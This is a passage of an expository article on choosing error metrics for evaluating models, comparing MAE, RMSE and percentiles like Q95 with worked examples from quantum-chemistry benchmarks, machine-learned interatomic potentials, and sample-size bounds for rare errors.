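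Chai and Draxler defended the RMSE without claiming that it is superior. They argued that it suits normally distributed errors, that it usually shows differences between models better, and that the MAE may not adequately reflect some large errors when there are many ordinary ones. They wanted researchers to report several measures. But if errors are normally distributed and centred on zero, the MAE determines the distribution almost as precisely as the RMSE does. One of their own examples, a set of predictions of nitrogen dioxide in the air, had ratios of RMSE to MAE between 1.63 and 2.29, well above the ratio for normally distributed errors.

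Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017) restated the case for the MAE in an *Eos* article, *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported*. They objected that squaring gives outliers "more weight than they may deserve" and so makes models look worse than they are. How much weight an outlier deserves depends on its consequences, which neither formula takes into account. Willmott et al. still call it essential to show the distribution of errors.

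Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, traces the disagreement back two centuries and argues that neither measure is inherently better. The choice should depend on the expected error distribution. If errors are independent and normal with a fixed spread σ, the probability of the observed errors is proportional to exp(−Σe²/2σ²), so the model with the smallest squared error makes the observations most probable. If errors follow a Laplace distribution with scale b, the expression is exp(−Σ|e|/b), and the model with the smallest absolute error makes the observations most probable. Other error distributions require other measures, or transforming the data first.

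This rule can identify the model the data support, but that may not be the model that is safer to use. When errors have heavier tails, someone following Hodson would replace squared error with a measure that gives large errors less weight. But if the harm from an error grows with its square, the user needs the average squared error whatever the distribution. Hodson recognises that a single measure may not be enough, and mentions river modellers who also check errors at a range of flow levels.

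### The forecasts that minimise each average

The choice of average also affects what a model learns to predict. Suppose a forecaster has to give one number for an uncertain outcome and raises it slightly. The absolute error grows for every outcome below the forecast and shrinks by the same amount for every outcome above it. Raising the forecast therefore helps as long as more than half of the outcomes are above it, so the best forecast for absolute error is the median. For squared error, the expected score of a forecast x is

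(variance of the outcome) + (mean − x)²,

which is smallest when x is the mean.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that a score can favour an uninformed forecaster over an informed one when it doesn't match the type of forecast. In a simulation of a volatile asset, one forecaster knew the process that generated the values and predicted the true mean each day, while another always predicted 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the uninformed forecaster had the lower MAE (0.96 against 0.97) because most values were small, but the informed forecaster had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61). The informed forecaster would have had an MAE of 0.86 by predicting the true median instead.

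The two forecasts can have opposite signs. In the Danish price data that Heiser and colleagues use, the difference between the day-ahead price and the balancing price since March 2025 has a median of €16.7 per MWh but a mean of −€3.3, because the balancing price sometimes spikes. A trader who sold an extra MWh a day ahead in every period and bought it back at the balancing price would have made money in most periods but lost money overall.

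Suppose a river is 1 metre deep on 95 days out of 100 and 9 metres deep on the other five, and nothing in the inputs distinguishes the days. Forecasting 1 metre every day minimises mean absolute error, while forecasting 1.4 metres minimises mean squared error, so neither metric produces a forecast of the spikes. A weather model trained on squared error smooths out storms in the same way when it cannot predict where they will form.

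## Reporting the whole distribution of errors

Developers can report the whole distribution of errors instead of a single average. In 2018, Pernot and Savin proposed publishing it as a curve, or as a few points on the curve, along with the uncertainty of each value. They were writing for chemists, but the method is not specific to chemistry.

### Building and reading the curve

The cumulative error curve starts at 0 and steps up by 1/n at each of the n absolute errors, taken from smallest to largest, so it reaches 1 at the largest. For example, ten test cases might have absolute errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.9 and 4.2. The curve rises to 0.1 at the smallest error and to 0.2 at the next. Two cases share an error of 0.3, so the curve rises two steps there, to 0.4. It reaches 1 at 4.2.

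A user who can tolerate errors of up to 1 finds 1 on the horizontal axis and reads up to the curve. Its height there is 0.7, so the estimated chance of staying within the tolerance is 70%. A user who wants 90% confidence reads across from 0.9 on the vertical axis, meets the curve at 1.9, and so has to accept errors of up to 1.9. Neither user could work this out from the MAE of these ten errors, which is 1.0. Both readings assume that the next case resembles the test cases.

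A stricter user might accept only methods whose largest test error is within the tolerance. Pernot and Savin rejected this rule because most methods make large errors on some molecules, so hardly any would qualify. Users therefore have to accept some risk, and they can use the curve to choose how much.

Tolerances vary between applications, so no published table can list the probability that every user needs, but a fixed percentile can serve as a common measure. Pernot and Savin recommend publishing Q95 and its standard error beside the usual statistics. They would also like to see the curve, and the individual errors in a machine-readable file, so that users can apply their own tolerances.

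In a 2020 follow-up, Pernot and Savin read the curve for G4MP2, an elaborate method for computing molecular energies. About 20% of its errors are larger than 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), the level chemists call "chemical accuracy", and 5% are larger than 2.2 kcal/mol. The method's published "accuracy" of 0.79 kcal/mol appears to meet that standard, but this figure is its MAE on 469 molecules.

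### Nine methods on 222 molecules

The main example in the 2018 paper is density functional approximations, which estimate a molecule's energy from the density of its electrons. Pernot and Savin used published results for nine of these methods on G3/99, a standard set of 222 molecules. The methods predicted each molecule's atomization energy, the energy needed to separate it into its atoms. Pernot and Savin divided each error by the number of atoms in the molecule, because errors in the total energy tend to grow with the size of the molecule.

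| Method | MAE | Median | Within 0.5 | Within 1 | Within 2 | Above the MAE | Q95 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B97-1 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 35% | 75% | 92% | 36% | 2.5 (1.8–3.3) |
| CAM-B3LYP | 0.90 | 0.3 | 62% | 76% | 86% | 24% | 3.9 (3.4–4.9) |
| PBE0 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 90% | 34% | 3.0 (2.5–4.0) |
| LC-ωPBE | 1.1 | 0.5 | 51% | 69% | 82% | 31% | 4.1 (3.4–5.5) |
| B3LYP | 1.2 | 0.8 | 29% | 68% | 86% | 27% | 4.4 (3.4–5.5) |
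| BLYP | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19% | 41% | 79% | 30% | 5.2 (4.3–6.4) |
| PW86PBE | 1.6 | 0.9 | 24% | 55% | 75% | 31% | 5.8 (4.2–7.7) |
| PBE | 2.8 | 2.2 | 6% | 18% | 45% | 37% | 7.6 (6.4–9.8) |
| BH&HLYP | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2% | 7% | 12% | 36% | 11.6 (10.3–12.4) |

B97-1, CAM-B3LYP and PBE0 have almost the same MAE, about 0.9 kcal/mol per atom, but a user who wants 95% confidence has to allow for an error of 2.5 kcal/mol per atom with B97-1 and 3.9 with CAM-B3LYP.

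The best choice depends on the tolerance. CAM-B3LYP has errors within 0.5 for 62% of the molecules, compared with 35% for B97-1. The two are level at a tolerance of 1, but at 2 B97-1 leads by 92% to 86%. Someone who needs very accurate results as often as possible would choose CAM-B3LYP, and someone who mainly wants to avoid errors above 2 would choose B97-1, but the MAE gives no reason to prefer either.

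Percentiles calculated from the MAE and the bias, assuming normal errors, were too low for nearly all of these methods. The table below shows the same calculation for the three leading methods, along with a version that uses the published standard deviation instead of the MAE.

| Q95, in kcal/mol per atom | B97-1 | PBE0 | CAM-B3LYP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors, from the MAE and bias | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
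| Normal errors, from the standard deviation and bias | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Measured | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

The MAE and bias make the three methods look nearly equal. The standard deviation distinguishes them much better and ranks them correctly, but it is still 0.7 too low for CAM-B3LYP, which has the heaviest tail.

### How uncertain each figure is

A different set of 222 molecules would have given different figures. The standard error of the MAE is the standard deviation of the absolute errors divided by √N, where N is the number of test cases. For CAM-B3LYP this is 1.34/√222, or about 0.09. The standard error of a point on the curve is

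√(C(1 − C) / N),

where C is the share of cases within the chosen tolerance. B3LYP stays within 2 kcal/mol for 86% of the molecules, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 91%.

Percentiles are harder. The textbook formula for Q95 takes the standard error of the proportion and divides it by the slope of the curve:

standard error of Q95 ≈ √(0.95 × 0.05 / N) / f(Q95).

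f(Q95) is the slope of the true curve at Q95, which is also the density of absolute errors there. The formula divides by it because where the curve is nearly flat, a small shift up or down moves the point where it crosses 0.95 a long way sideways. But the slope must also be estimated from the data, and only about 11 of the 222 errors are larger than Q95. When Pernot and Savin applied the formula to B3LYP, the resulting intervals became unreliable above roughly the 80th percentile.

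They used the bootstrap instead, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the test:

1. Draw 222 errors at random from the 222 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw. Some errors will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate Q95 for the new set.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This gave the Q95 intervals in the table of nine methods. With 222 molecules in the test, such an interval runs roughly from the 18th-largest error to the fifth-largest, so the estimate depends on little more than a dozen molecules.

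The bootstrap can never draw an error larger than the largest in the test, and it treats the cases as independent. Pernot and Savin think their standard errors are probably too small, because the errors of similar molecules tend to be similar.

Pernot and Savin also checked how many cases it takes to tell Q90 from Q95. They drew 10,000 samples of normal errors at each of many sizes between 10 and 500. The true values are 1.64 and 1.96 standard deviations, but in samples of fewer than 100, the average estimate of either percentile fell inside the other's 95% interval. The two intervals stopped overlapping only at about 400 cases. Subsets of the B3LYP errors gave a similar result, so they advise against trusting a Q95 from fewer than about 100 cases.

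When two models are compared on the same cases, a hard case often causes a large error in both. In their 2020 follow-up, Pernot and Savin therefore resampled molecules, keeping the two models' errors for each molecule together. Accounting for this pairing can change the conclusion. In the updated analysis of G3/99, Q95 was 2.7 for B97-1 and 3.3 for PBE0. If the true values were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about 33% of the time according to a calculation that ignores the pairing, but only 2% according to one that includes it.

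The updated figures differ slightly from those of 2018 because the follow-up uses the Harrell–Davis estimator, which takes a weighted average of all the sorted errors instead of relying on the one or two nearest the percentile. This gives steadier results in small samples. Using this estimator, Pernot and Savin found that comparing two Q95s requires at least 60 cases to keep false alarms acceptably rare, compared with 30 for two MAEs. Detecting a real difference can require many more. In a simulation with strongly correlated normal errors and true Q95s of 2.16 and 1.97, detecting the difference took about 250 cases with the Harrell–Davis estimator and about 380 with a standard one.

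### How much the ranking changes

On G3/99, replacing the MAE with Q95 barely changes the ranking of methods. In the 2018 results, PBE0 and CAM-B3LYP swap second and third place, and the other seven methods keep their positions. The swap could be due to chance, since the two MAEs differ by 0.02 and each has a standard error of 0.08 or 0.09. BLYP and PW86PBE are just as hard to separate by MAE. Pernot and Savin suggest sorting methods into groups rather than giving each its own rank. They find the agreement between the MAE and Q95 rankings reassuring for anyone thinking of adopting Q95.

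The agreement weakens the case for using Q95 to rank methods on this dataset, though the two rankings can conflict on others. Q95 is still useful as a guide to the errors a user should expect, because knowing that B3LYP ranks fifth by either measure does not help someone decide whether to allow for an error of 1.2 or 4.4.

In the paired analysis of 2020, Q95 separates the top-ranked methods more clearly than MAE does. B97-1 is clearly first by Q95. By MAE it is also ahead of CAM-B3LYP and PBE0, but Pernot and Savin put the chance that this order is wrong at 29% for CAM-B3LYP and 12% for PBE0.

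The same analysis also measures how often each method has the smaller error on the same molecule, which separate curves for the two methods cannot show. CAM-B3LYP has a smaller error than B97-1 on 67% of the molecules, by 0.6 on average. On the other 33% its error is larger, by 1.3 on average and by as much as 4. The frequent small gains and the rarer large losses nearly cancel, so the two MAEs are almost equal.

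Rankings by Q95 can also be unstable. Another dataset in the follow-up contains the polarizabilities of 135 molecules, which measure how easily an electric field distorts their electrons. The reference values came from experiments, some with uncertainties above 10%, and the researchers who compiled the data had flagged eight outliers. Removing those eight hardly affected the ranking by MAE, but it moved one method, M11, from first to last by Q95. The Q95s of all seven methods were between 10% and 11%, with standard errors of one or two percentage points, so the differences were too small to rank the methods reliably.

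### Errors that grow with the size of the case

A percentile describes the mix of cases in the test, and it can mislead badly when errors follow a trend. Suppose a model's error is always 0.2 per atom and the test molecules have between 2 and 20 atoms. No test error exceeds 4, so Q95 cannot exceed 4. For a molecule of 40 atoms, the error is 8. A user who relied on Q95 would expect a larger error at most 5% of the time, but would get one for every molecule of that size.

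For the atomization energies in G3/99, the errors of B3LYP, BLYP, BH&HLYP and B97-1 in the total energy rise roughly linearly with the number of atoms. Pernot and Savin expect B3LYP's errors to exceed any in the dataset once a molecule of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen has more than 40 atoms. They therefore calculated no percentiles for total energies.

Dividing the errors by the number of atoms removes most of the trend and changes the ranking more than switching from MAE to Q95 does. B97-1 has the fourth-lowest MAE for total energies (6.1 kcal/mol, against 4.2 for CAM-B3LYP) but the lowest MAE per atom.

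A histogram of the errors will not reveal a trend of this kind, because it doesn't show which molecule each error came from. The histogram for B3LYP's total energies has a single peak, sharper than a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, and a longer tail on the positive side. But a scatter plot of the same errors against the true energies splits into two branches. The main branch slopes steadily upwards, and most of its molecules contain only carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. The other branch is almost vertical, and every molecule in it contains some other element.

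Dividing by the number of atoms does not remove this second problem, and a percentile from a mixed population depends on the proportions of the mixture. Suppose a model errs by less than 1 on ordinary molecules and by 4 on unusual ones. Q95 is 4 if 10% of the test molecules are unusual, but below 1 if only 4% are, although the model is the same. Computing separate percentiles for each group would avoid this, but each would be estimated from fewer molecules. Pernot and Savin did not split the set, both for simplicity and to treat all nine methods alike, since the split matters for some methods and not for others.

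Another plot helps show whether an extreme error comes from the model or from a faulty reference value. It gives each method its own axis and joins the errors for the same molecule with a line. A wrong reference value should produce an outlier for every method. In G3/99, nitrogen dioxide was an outlier for seven of the nine methods, but no molecule was an outlier for all nine. Pernot and Savin concluded that the extreme errors came mainly from the methods, so they had no good reason to delete any. In the 2020 follow-up, the same kind of plot showed that two oxides in a set of 23 metal oxides were outliers for all six methods, so Pernot and Savin removed both before comparing the methods.

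### Chemistry papers in 2025 and 2026

Averages and maxima are still the usual statistics in computational chemistry. *Gold-Standard Chemical Database 137 (GSCDB137)* (2025), a large collection of reference energies, compares density functionals mainly by their MAE on each subset. *Single-electron Fluorine Bonding. I. The SEFB-15 and CSFB-14 Benchmark Datasets* (2026) lists no percentile among the measures that studies of interactions between molecules "routinely" employ, which are the mean signed error, the MAE, the root mean square deviation, the maximum and the mean percentage deviation. *Benchmarking electronic-structure methods for the description of dark transitions in carbonyls* (2025) has a similar list and measures the worst case by the largest error in the test.

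Other papers give some information about the shape of the distribution. *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (2026) scales the RMSE and the MAE by the results of the same panel of established methods, then divides the scaled RMSE by the scaled MAE. A ratio above 1 indicates a heavier tail than that of the best methods in the panel.

*From Promise to Practice* (2025), which tests quantum computers on chemistry problems, plots the full spread of errors for 124 atomization energies and compares medians and quartiles. It also finds that the outliers differ between methods, as they did in G3/99. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (2025) plots percentage errors in the band gaps of solids, which determine how well the solids conduct electricity. For one method, a few extreme cases raise the mean to 29%, while the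 median is 7%.

*MERCE* (2026), which presents a way to estimate very accurate molecular energies from calculations that require less computation, comes closest to the recommendation. It notes that a dataset's MAE can hide isolated large errors, and it tabulates the median, Q95 and maximum beside it. It also reports how many cases each figure covers. In its largest dataset, the method's input check rejected seven of 65 cases and two had no reference value, so Q95 describes only the other 56.

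The remaining five datasets have between 12 and 18 cases each, far fewer than the 100 that Pernot and Savin advise. In a test of fewer than 20 cases, each case is more than 5% of the total, so the cumulative curve reaches 0.95 only at the largest error, and the Q95 read directly from it is the maximum. Any lower figure has to come from interpolating between errors or some other smoothing. For the 15 calculations on hydrogen fluoride with a stretched bond, *MERCE* gives a Q95 of 345 millionths of a hartree (the atomic unit of energy) and a maximum of 781. With so few cases, a list of the individual errors would be more useful than a percentile and take up hardly more space.

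## When the model with the smaller average error makes the larger mistakes

On the G3/99 molecules, the MAE and Q95 ranked nine conventional methods in almost the same order. The two measures gave different rankings when Pernot, Huang and Savin compared a conventional method with a machine-learning model in *Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking*. The machine-learning model had a slightly lower average error, but its largest errors were much larger.

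### A learned model against a conventional method

The data cover 7,211 small molecules, each with up to seven atoms other than hydrogen. The reference values are atomization energies from a quantum-mechanical calculation that takes a great deal of computing time, so errors are measured against that calculation, not against experiment. The conventional method, MP2, approximates the same physics with less computation. The learned model, SLATM-L2, was given the reference energies of 1,000 randomly chosen molecules, and it predicts the energy of a new molecule from its similarity to each of them. The other 6,211 molecules formed the test set. The table also includes HF, a cruder approximation than MP2, and gives energies in kcal/mol.

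| Measure | SLATM-L2 | MP2 | HF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1.26 | 1.31 | 2.38 |
| RMSE | 2.44 | 1.67 | 3.13 |
| Q95 | 4.7 | 3.35 | 6.1 |
| Share within 1 kcal/mol | 65% | 46% | 27% |
| Kurtosis | 29 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

SLATM-L2 has a lower MAE than MP2, but only by 0.05. The standard errors of the two MAEs are 0.03 and 0.01, so it would be fairer to call this a tie. The Q95 of SLATM-L2 is higher by 1.35, about twelve times the standard error of the difference. For 95% confidence, a user of SLATM-L2 has to allow for an error 40% larger than with MP2.

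The cumulative error curves cross near 3 kcal/mol. Below that threshold SLATM-L2 has the larger share of cases within tolerance, and above it MP2 does. Two models with equal MAEs must have curves that cross, unless the curves are identical. A case with an error of e exceeds every threshold between 0 and e, so adding up the share of cases that exceed each threshold gives the average error:

MAE = ∫₀^∞ (1 − C(t)) dt.

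The MAE is the area above the cumulative distribution curve of the absolute errors. If two models have the same MAE, the one with a larger share of its errors within small thresholds must have a smaller share within some larger thresholds.

Curves can also cross when the MAEs are far apart. SLATM-L2 makes more errors larger than about 8 kcal/mol than HF does, even though HF's MAE is almost twice as large and its RMSE and Q95 are also higher.

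### Kurtosis and the two kinds of error

Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are relative to its spread. It is the average of the fourth power of each error's distance from the mean error, measured in standard deviations. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its width. MP2's errors have a kurtosis of 3.3, close to that value, while SLATM-L2's have a kurtosis of 29.

Kurtosis is an average of fourth powers, so it depends on very few cases. SLATM-L2's worst error, 27.9 kcal/mol, is more than 11 standard deviations, and that one molecule adds about 2.8 to the kurtosis. Seven molecules with errors above 20 kcal/mol account for about 12 of the total kurtosis of 29. Kurtosis also doesn't measure the size of the errors in kcal/mol, so a model with tiny errors and a few moderate ones can have a higher kurtosis than a model that is always badly wrong.

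Pernot, Huang and Savin described SLATM-L2's errors as a mixture of two normal distributions, both centred near zero. About 83% of the errors belong to a narrow distribution with a standard deviation of 0.87, and 17% to a wide one with a standard deviation of 5.5. The wide distribution accounts for 56% of the mixture's MAE and 89% of its mean squared error. Even this mixture underestimates the extremes, as it implies about 0.3 errors above 20 kcal/mol in a test of this size, whereas the real test had at least seven. A close fit required four normal distributions.

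To see which molecules the wide part contains, the researchers picked out the 350 molecules, about 6% of the test set, whose errors were more than five of the narrow part's standard deviations (about 4.35 kcal/mol) from the centre. They then grouped the molecules by their total number of double bonds and rings, estimated from the chemical formula. Molecules with none or with six hardly appear among the 350, but 12% of those with four do. The largest error in each group rises almost steadily as this number increases from zero to four.

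The pattern shows where the model is weak, but we can't use it to predict individual failures, since 88% of the molecules with four double bonds or rings are not among the 350. Gaps in the training data explain some of the failures. All 12 test molecules with the formula C₄H₈N₂S are among the 350, and the training data contained no molecule with that formula. But the training data included 25 molecules with the formula C₆H₉N, and the model was still wrong by 24.5 kcal/mol on another molecule with that formula. The model also did well on molecules with six double bonds or rings, although almost none of their formulas appeared in the training data.

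### Training on the worst cases

Pernot, Huang and Savin next moved the 350 molecules from the test set to the training set and retrained the model. As a control, they did the same with 350 molecules chosen at random. They also recalculated the original model's scores without the 350 worst cases, to separate the effect of learning from the effect of an easier test.

| Measure | Original model | Original model, 350 worst removed from test | Retrained with 350 random cases | Retrained with 350 worst cases |
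|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Test cases | 6,211 | 5,861 | 5,861 | 5,861 |
| MAE | 1.26 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| RMSE | 2.44 | 1.20 | 1.89 | 1.20 |
| Q95 | 4.7 | 2.71 | 3.15 | 2.49 |
| Share within 1 kcal/mol | 65% | 69% | 74% | 71% |
| Kurtosis | 29 | 4.8 | 46 | 8.1 |

Adding the worst cases cut Q95 from 4.7 to 2.49, and adding random cases cut it to 3.15. The two retrained models differed less in MAE, at 0.83 and 0.95. The researchers concluded that the worst cases improve the error distribution more than random ones do, and suggested that developers could build training sets by repeating the procedure.

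Most of the improvement from removing the worst cases is circular, however, because dropping them from the test lowers Q95 to 2.71 without any retraining, about 90% of the total fall. Retraining lowers it further only to 2.49, a gain the researchers call minor but consistent. Kurtosis rose from 4.8 to 8.1 in the same step, which suggests that retraining created some new large errors among molecules the model had previously predicted well.

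The control is a better measure of learning. The random selection included only 22 of the 350 worst cases, so the remaining test set was about as hard as the original. Q95 still fell by a third and the MAE by a quarter. The two retrained models were tested on sets of different difficulty, so their scores don't show which would do better on new molecules. To find out, a developer would need a third set of molecules that wasn't used to find the failures or for training, with hard cases in their natural proportion.

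The reversal is also clearer in the control than in the original comparison. The model retrained on random cases has a much lower MAE than MP2 (0.95 against 1.31) and a slightly lower Q95 (3.15 against 3.35), but its RMSE is higher (1.89 against 1.67) and its largest errors exceed MP2's. With more data, MP2 becomes the safer choice only further into the tail of the error distribution.

### Accurate forces and wrong motion

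SLATM-L2's test contained the hard molecules in the same proportion as the full collection. Other tests, such as the standard one for machine-learned interatomic potentials, contain very few of the cases that matter most in use. These potentials predict the energy of a group of atoms, and the force on each atom, from the atoms' positions. Researchers use them for molecular dynamics, a simulation that calculates the forces, moves every atom a tiny distance and repeats this up to millions of times. But the standard test measures their average force error on a stored set of atomic arrangements.

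Liu, He and Mo (2023) examined six potentials for silicon in *Discrepancies and error evaluation metrics for machine learning interatomic potentials*. One of their tests used 100 snapshots of a crystal with an interstitial, an extra atom between the regular positions. For most of the potentials, the RMSE of the forces was below 0.3 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å), compared with a typical force of about 1.7 eV/Å.

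They then simulated how the extra atom moves through the crystal. The activation energy, which describes how strongly this movement depends on temperature, was 0.30 eV in a quantum-mechanical simulation, 0.12 eV with one potential and 0.74 eV with another. With a third potential, the crystal melted at temperatures where it should have stayed solid.

Diffusion depends on the few atoms hopping between sites at any moment. For most of the potentials, between 8% and 25% of these atoms had force errors above 0.5 eV/Å. A quantum calculation with coarser settings than the reference made errors that large on fewer than 0.5% of them. Hopping atoms make up less than 1% of typical test sets, so an extra error of 0.5 eV/Å on each would raise the MAE by less than 0.005 eV/Å.

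Liu, He and Mo therefore scored potentials by the area under the cumulative error curves for hopping atoms alone, with one curve for the size of the force and another for its direction. This is still a kind of average, but it excludes the thousands of atoms whose forces are easy to predict. They also replaced 54% of the training structures with ones that contained migrating interstitials, keeping the total the same. Four of the retrained potentials gave activation energies between 0.20 and 0.33 eV, close to the 0.25 to 0.30 eV from quantum simulations. This is stronger evidence of learning than a lower error on an easier test, because activation energy is a different outcome from force error. Across 135 potentials, though, those that predicted forces on interstitials more accurately tended to be less accurate for atoms moving into vacant sites.

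Inaccurate forces can also make a simulation collapse. In *Forces Are Not Enough*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared seven models on small molecules, water, a peptide and a solid that conducts lithium. For water, they ran five simulations per model, each lasting up to 500 picoseconds (500,000 steps). They recorded how long each one ran before its structure became physically unrealistic.

| Model | Force MAE, in thousandths of an eV/Å | Average stable time, in ps |
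|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 |
| GemNet-dT | 1.3 | 7 |
| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 |
| SchNet | 9.5 | 232 |
| ForceNet | 10.9 | 7 |

The three models with the lowest force errors each failed, on average, within the first tenth of the run. DeepPot-SE had eight times the error of GemNet-T, but it lasted ten times as long and estimated the diffusion of water accurately.

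The failures usually began when a few atoms moved into an unrealistic arrangement. The model predicted enormous forces there, and the disturbance quickly spread to the rest of the system. The test structures included no such arrangements because they all came from the reference simulation. Nine times as much data of the same kind did not stabilise the three most accurate models, and shorter time steps did not help GemNet-T.

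The mismatch did not occur in every system. For the lithium conductor, most models completed their simulations, and those with lower force errors tended to estimate more accurately how fast lithium moves. A stable simulation can still be inaccurate. ForceNet completed every simulation of naphthalene but got the distances between atoms badly wrong.

### What evaluations test now

Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 run simulations or check physical behaviour directly. *MLIPAudit* (2025) simulates large biological molecules for 100 ps and looks for sudden jumps in temperature and drifting hydrogen atoms. *MLIP Arena* (2025) simulates heating materials to 3,000 kelvin and compressing them to about five million times atmospheric pressure. It also simulates burning hydrogen, and finds no correlation between how well a model reproduces the reaction and how accurate it is on bulk crystals. Many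 models that rank highly on crystals do poorly on isolated pairs of atoms, possibly because errors in the individual interactions cancel out inside a crystal.

Simulations are slow and mostly sample ordinary arrangements of atoms, so Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose a Bond Smoothness Characterization Test in *From Evaluation to Design*. The test targets potentials whose energy does not vary smoothly as atoms move, a fault that standard energy and force errors can miss. *E2Former-V3* (2026), which presents a new potential, treats averaged force error as no guide to how usable a model is in simulations, and argues for reporting failures as well as averages.

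The problem seen in water also occurred in simulations of a cadmium selenide particle. In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals*, Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues (2026) trained five models on the same 1,000 arrangements of the particle's 149 atoms. Allegro had the lowest force MAE, at 0.012 to 0.014 eV/Å, but was unstable in simulations of 1,000 ps. NequIP completed the run, although its MAE was about twice as high.

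Usman and colleagues then tried to repair the unstable models with a more careful version of training on the worst cases. They trained ten copies of each model and looked for arrangements on which the copies disagreed, so they did not need to know the errors in advance. They calculated the true forces for a selection of these arrangements and added them to the training data. They kept 2,000 held-out arrangements separate from this process. MACE became stable after 34 additions, but Allegro was still unstable after 95 and PaiNN after 100. Each result comes from one starting structure at one temperature, so the ranking may not apply to other particles. The researchers expect that more varied training data may hardly change the average error, even when it makes simulations more stable.

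Replacing the average with the largest force error doesn't solve the problem either. Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, point out that a force error changes the system's energy only to the extent that atoms move along the error's direction. They started two simulations of a lithium battery interface from the same structure with the same kinetic energy, but with the atoms moving in different directions. After 0.25 femtoseconds, the maximum force error was 11.6% larger in one simulation than in the other, but the force errors in that simulation had done 36.1% less work on the atoms. The result covers only the first moments of a simulation, but it shows that the largest error is not necessarily the most harmful.

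Some evidence also supports using average error. In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) changed one design choice at a time in a new model and checked whether simulations of an isolated system kept its total energy constant, as physics requires. Limiting the number of neighbouring atoms the model considers raised the force MAE only from 43.96 to 44.11 meV/Å, but the simulations no longer conserved energy. Among the models that passed this check, lower average test error was associated with clearly better predictions of thermal conductivity and vibrational entropy. The researchers suggest using average error to guide development once a model has passed this check.

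### How to tell whether a ranking can reverse

Jin, Corradi and Swanson (2016), in *Robust Forecast Comparison*, worked out when the choice of error measure doesn't affect how two models rank. They considered every measure in which a larger error never counts for less than a smaller one. If the measures also ignore the sign of the error, one model is at least as good as the other on all of them exactly when its cumulative error curve is never below the other's. If the curves cross, some measures favour one model and some favour the other.

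Many measures, including the MAE and the mean squared error, also give each extra unit of error at least as much weight as the one before. One model is at least as good as another on all of these measures exactly when its average of max(|e| − t, 0) is no larger than the other's at every threshold t. At t = 0 this average is the MAE, and at high thresholds it depends only on the largest errors. SLATM-L2 has the lower average at t = 0 and MP2 has the lower one from about 3 kcal/mol upwards, so neither is better on every measure. Such a reversal requires one model with a tall, narrow peak of small errors and a long tail, and another with a broader peak and a shorter tail.

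The simplest check is to plot the difference between the two curves and see whether it changes sign. Jin and colleagues recommend starting with this plot and then running a statistical test, because an apparent crossing may be due to chance.

Readers can also detect some crossings from published averages. If one model has the lower MAE and the other the lower RMSE, their curves on that test must cross. The curves can still cross when one model has the lower value of both, as with SLATM-L2 and HF. A large difference between the models' ratios of RMSE to MAE is another warning sign. The ratio is 1.94 for SLATM-L2, 1.27 for MP2 and 1.32 for HF.

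These checks can miss failures on cases that the test barely covers. Suppose one potential's average error is lower than another's by a on ordinary atoms and higher by b on hopping atoms. Its overall MAE is lower if hopping atoms make up less than a / (a + b) of the test. With a = 0.01 eV/Å and b = 0.4 eV/Å, that share is 2.4%, so the potential would have the lower MAE on a test with 1% hopping atoms and the higher MAE on one with 5%.

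Even with separate averages for the two groups, a user would need to know what proportion of each to expect. In a simulation, these proportions are hard to know in advance because each force error affects which arrangements come next.

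## How many test cases a claim about rare errors needs

The largest error in a test is a poor guide to how large errors can get, but testers can use it to bound how often later errors will be larger. The bound depends on the number of test cases and holds for any error distribution, as long as the cases met in use come from the same source as the test cases.

### The chance of exceeding the largest test error

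Mix N test cases with one new case. If all N + 1 come independently from the same source, and no two errors are exactly equal, each case is equally likely to have the largest error. The new case therefore has it with probability

1 / (N + 1),

which is why Junike and Oesting look beyond the maximum test error of a neural network. With M new cases, the largest of the N + M errors is still equally likely to belong to any of them. At least one new error exceeds the test maximum with probability

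M / (N + M).

| Uses after a test of 1,000 cases | Chance of an error above the test maximum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 90.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

Over a million uses, the expected number of errors larger than the largest test error is 1,000,000/1,001, or about 999. The actual number depends on whether the test happened to include an unusually large error, but nine times out of ten it will be between about 50 and 3,000. For a 95% chance that no error in a million uses exceeds the largest test error, a developer would need 19 million test cases.

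None of this shows how much larger the new errors will be.

### The zero-failure rule

Often a user has a tolerance in mind before the test, such as an error of 10, and wants to claim that at most a share p of cases exceed it. If the true share is p, the chance that N independent cases all stay within the tolerance is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

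A test of that many cases with no exceedance supports the claim with 95% confidence, meaning that if the true share were larger than p, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no exceedance. This doesn't give the claim a 95% chance of being true, because that chance also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2005) gives a Bayesian version that does calculate this chance. It requires almost the same number of cases if every share was equally plausible beforehand.

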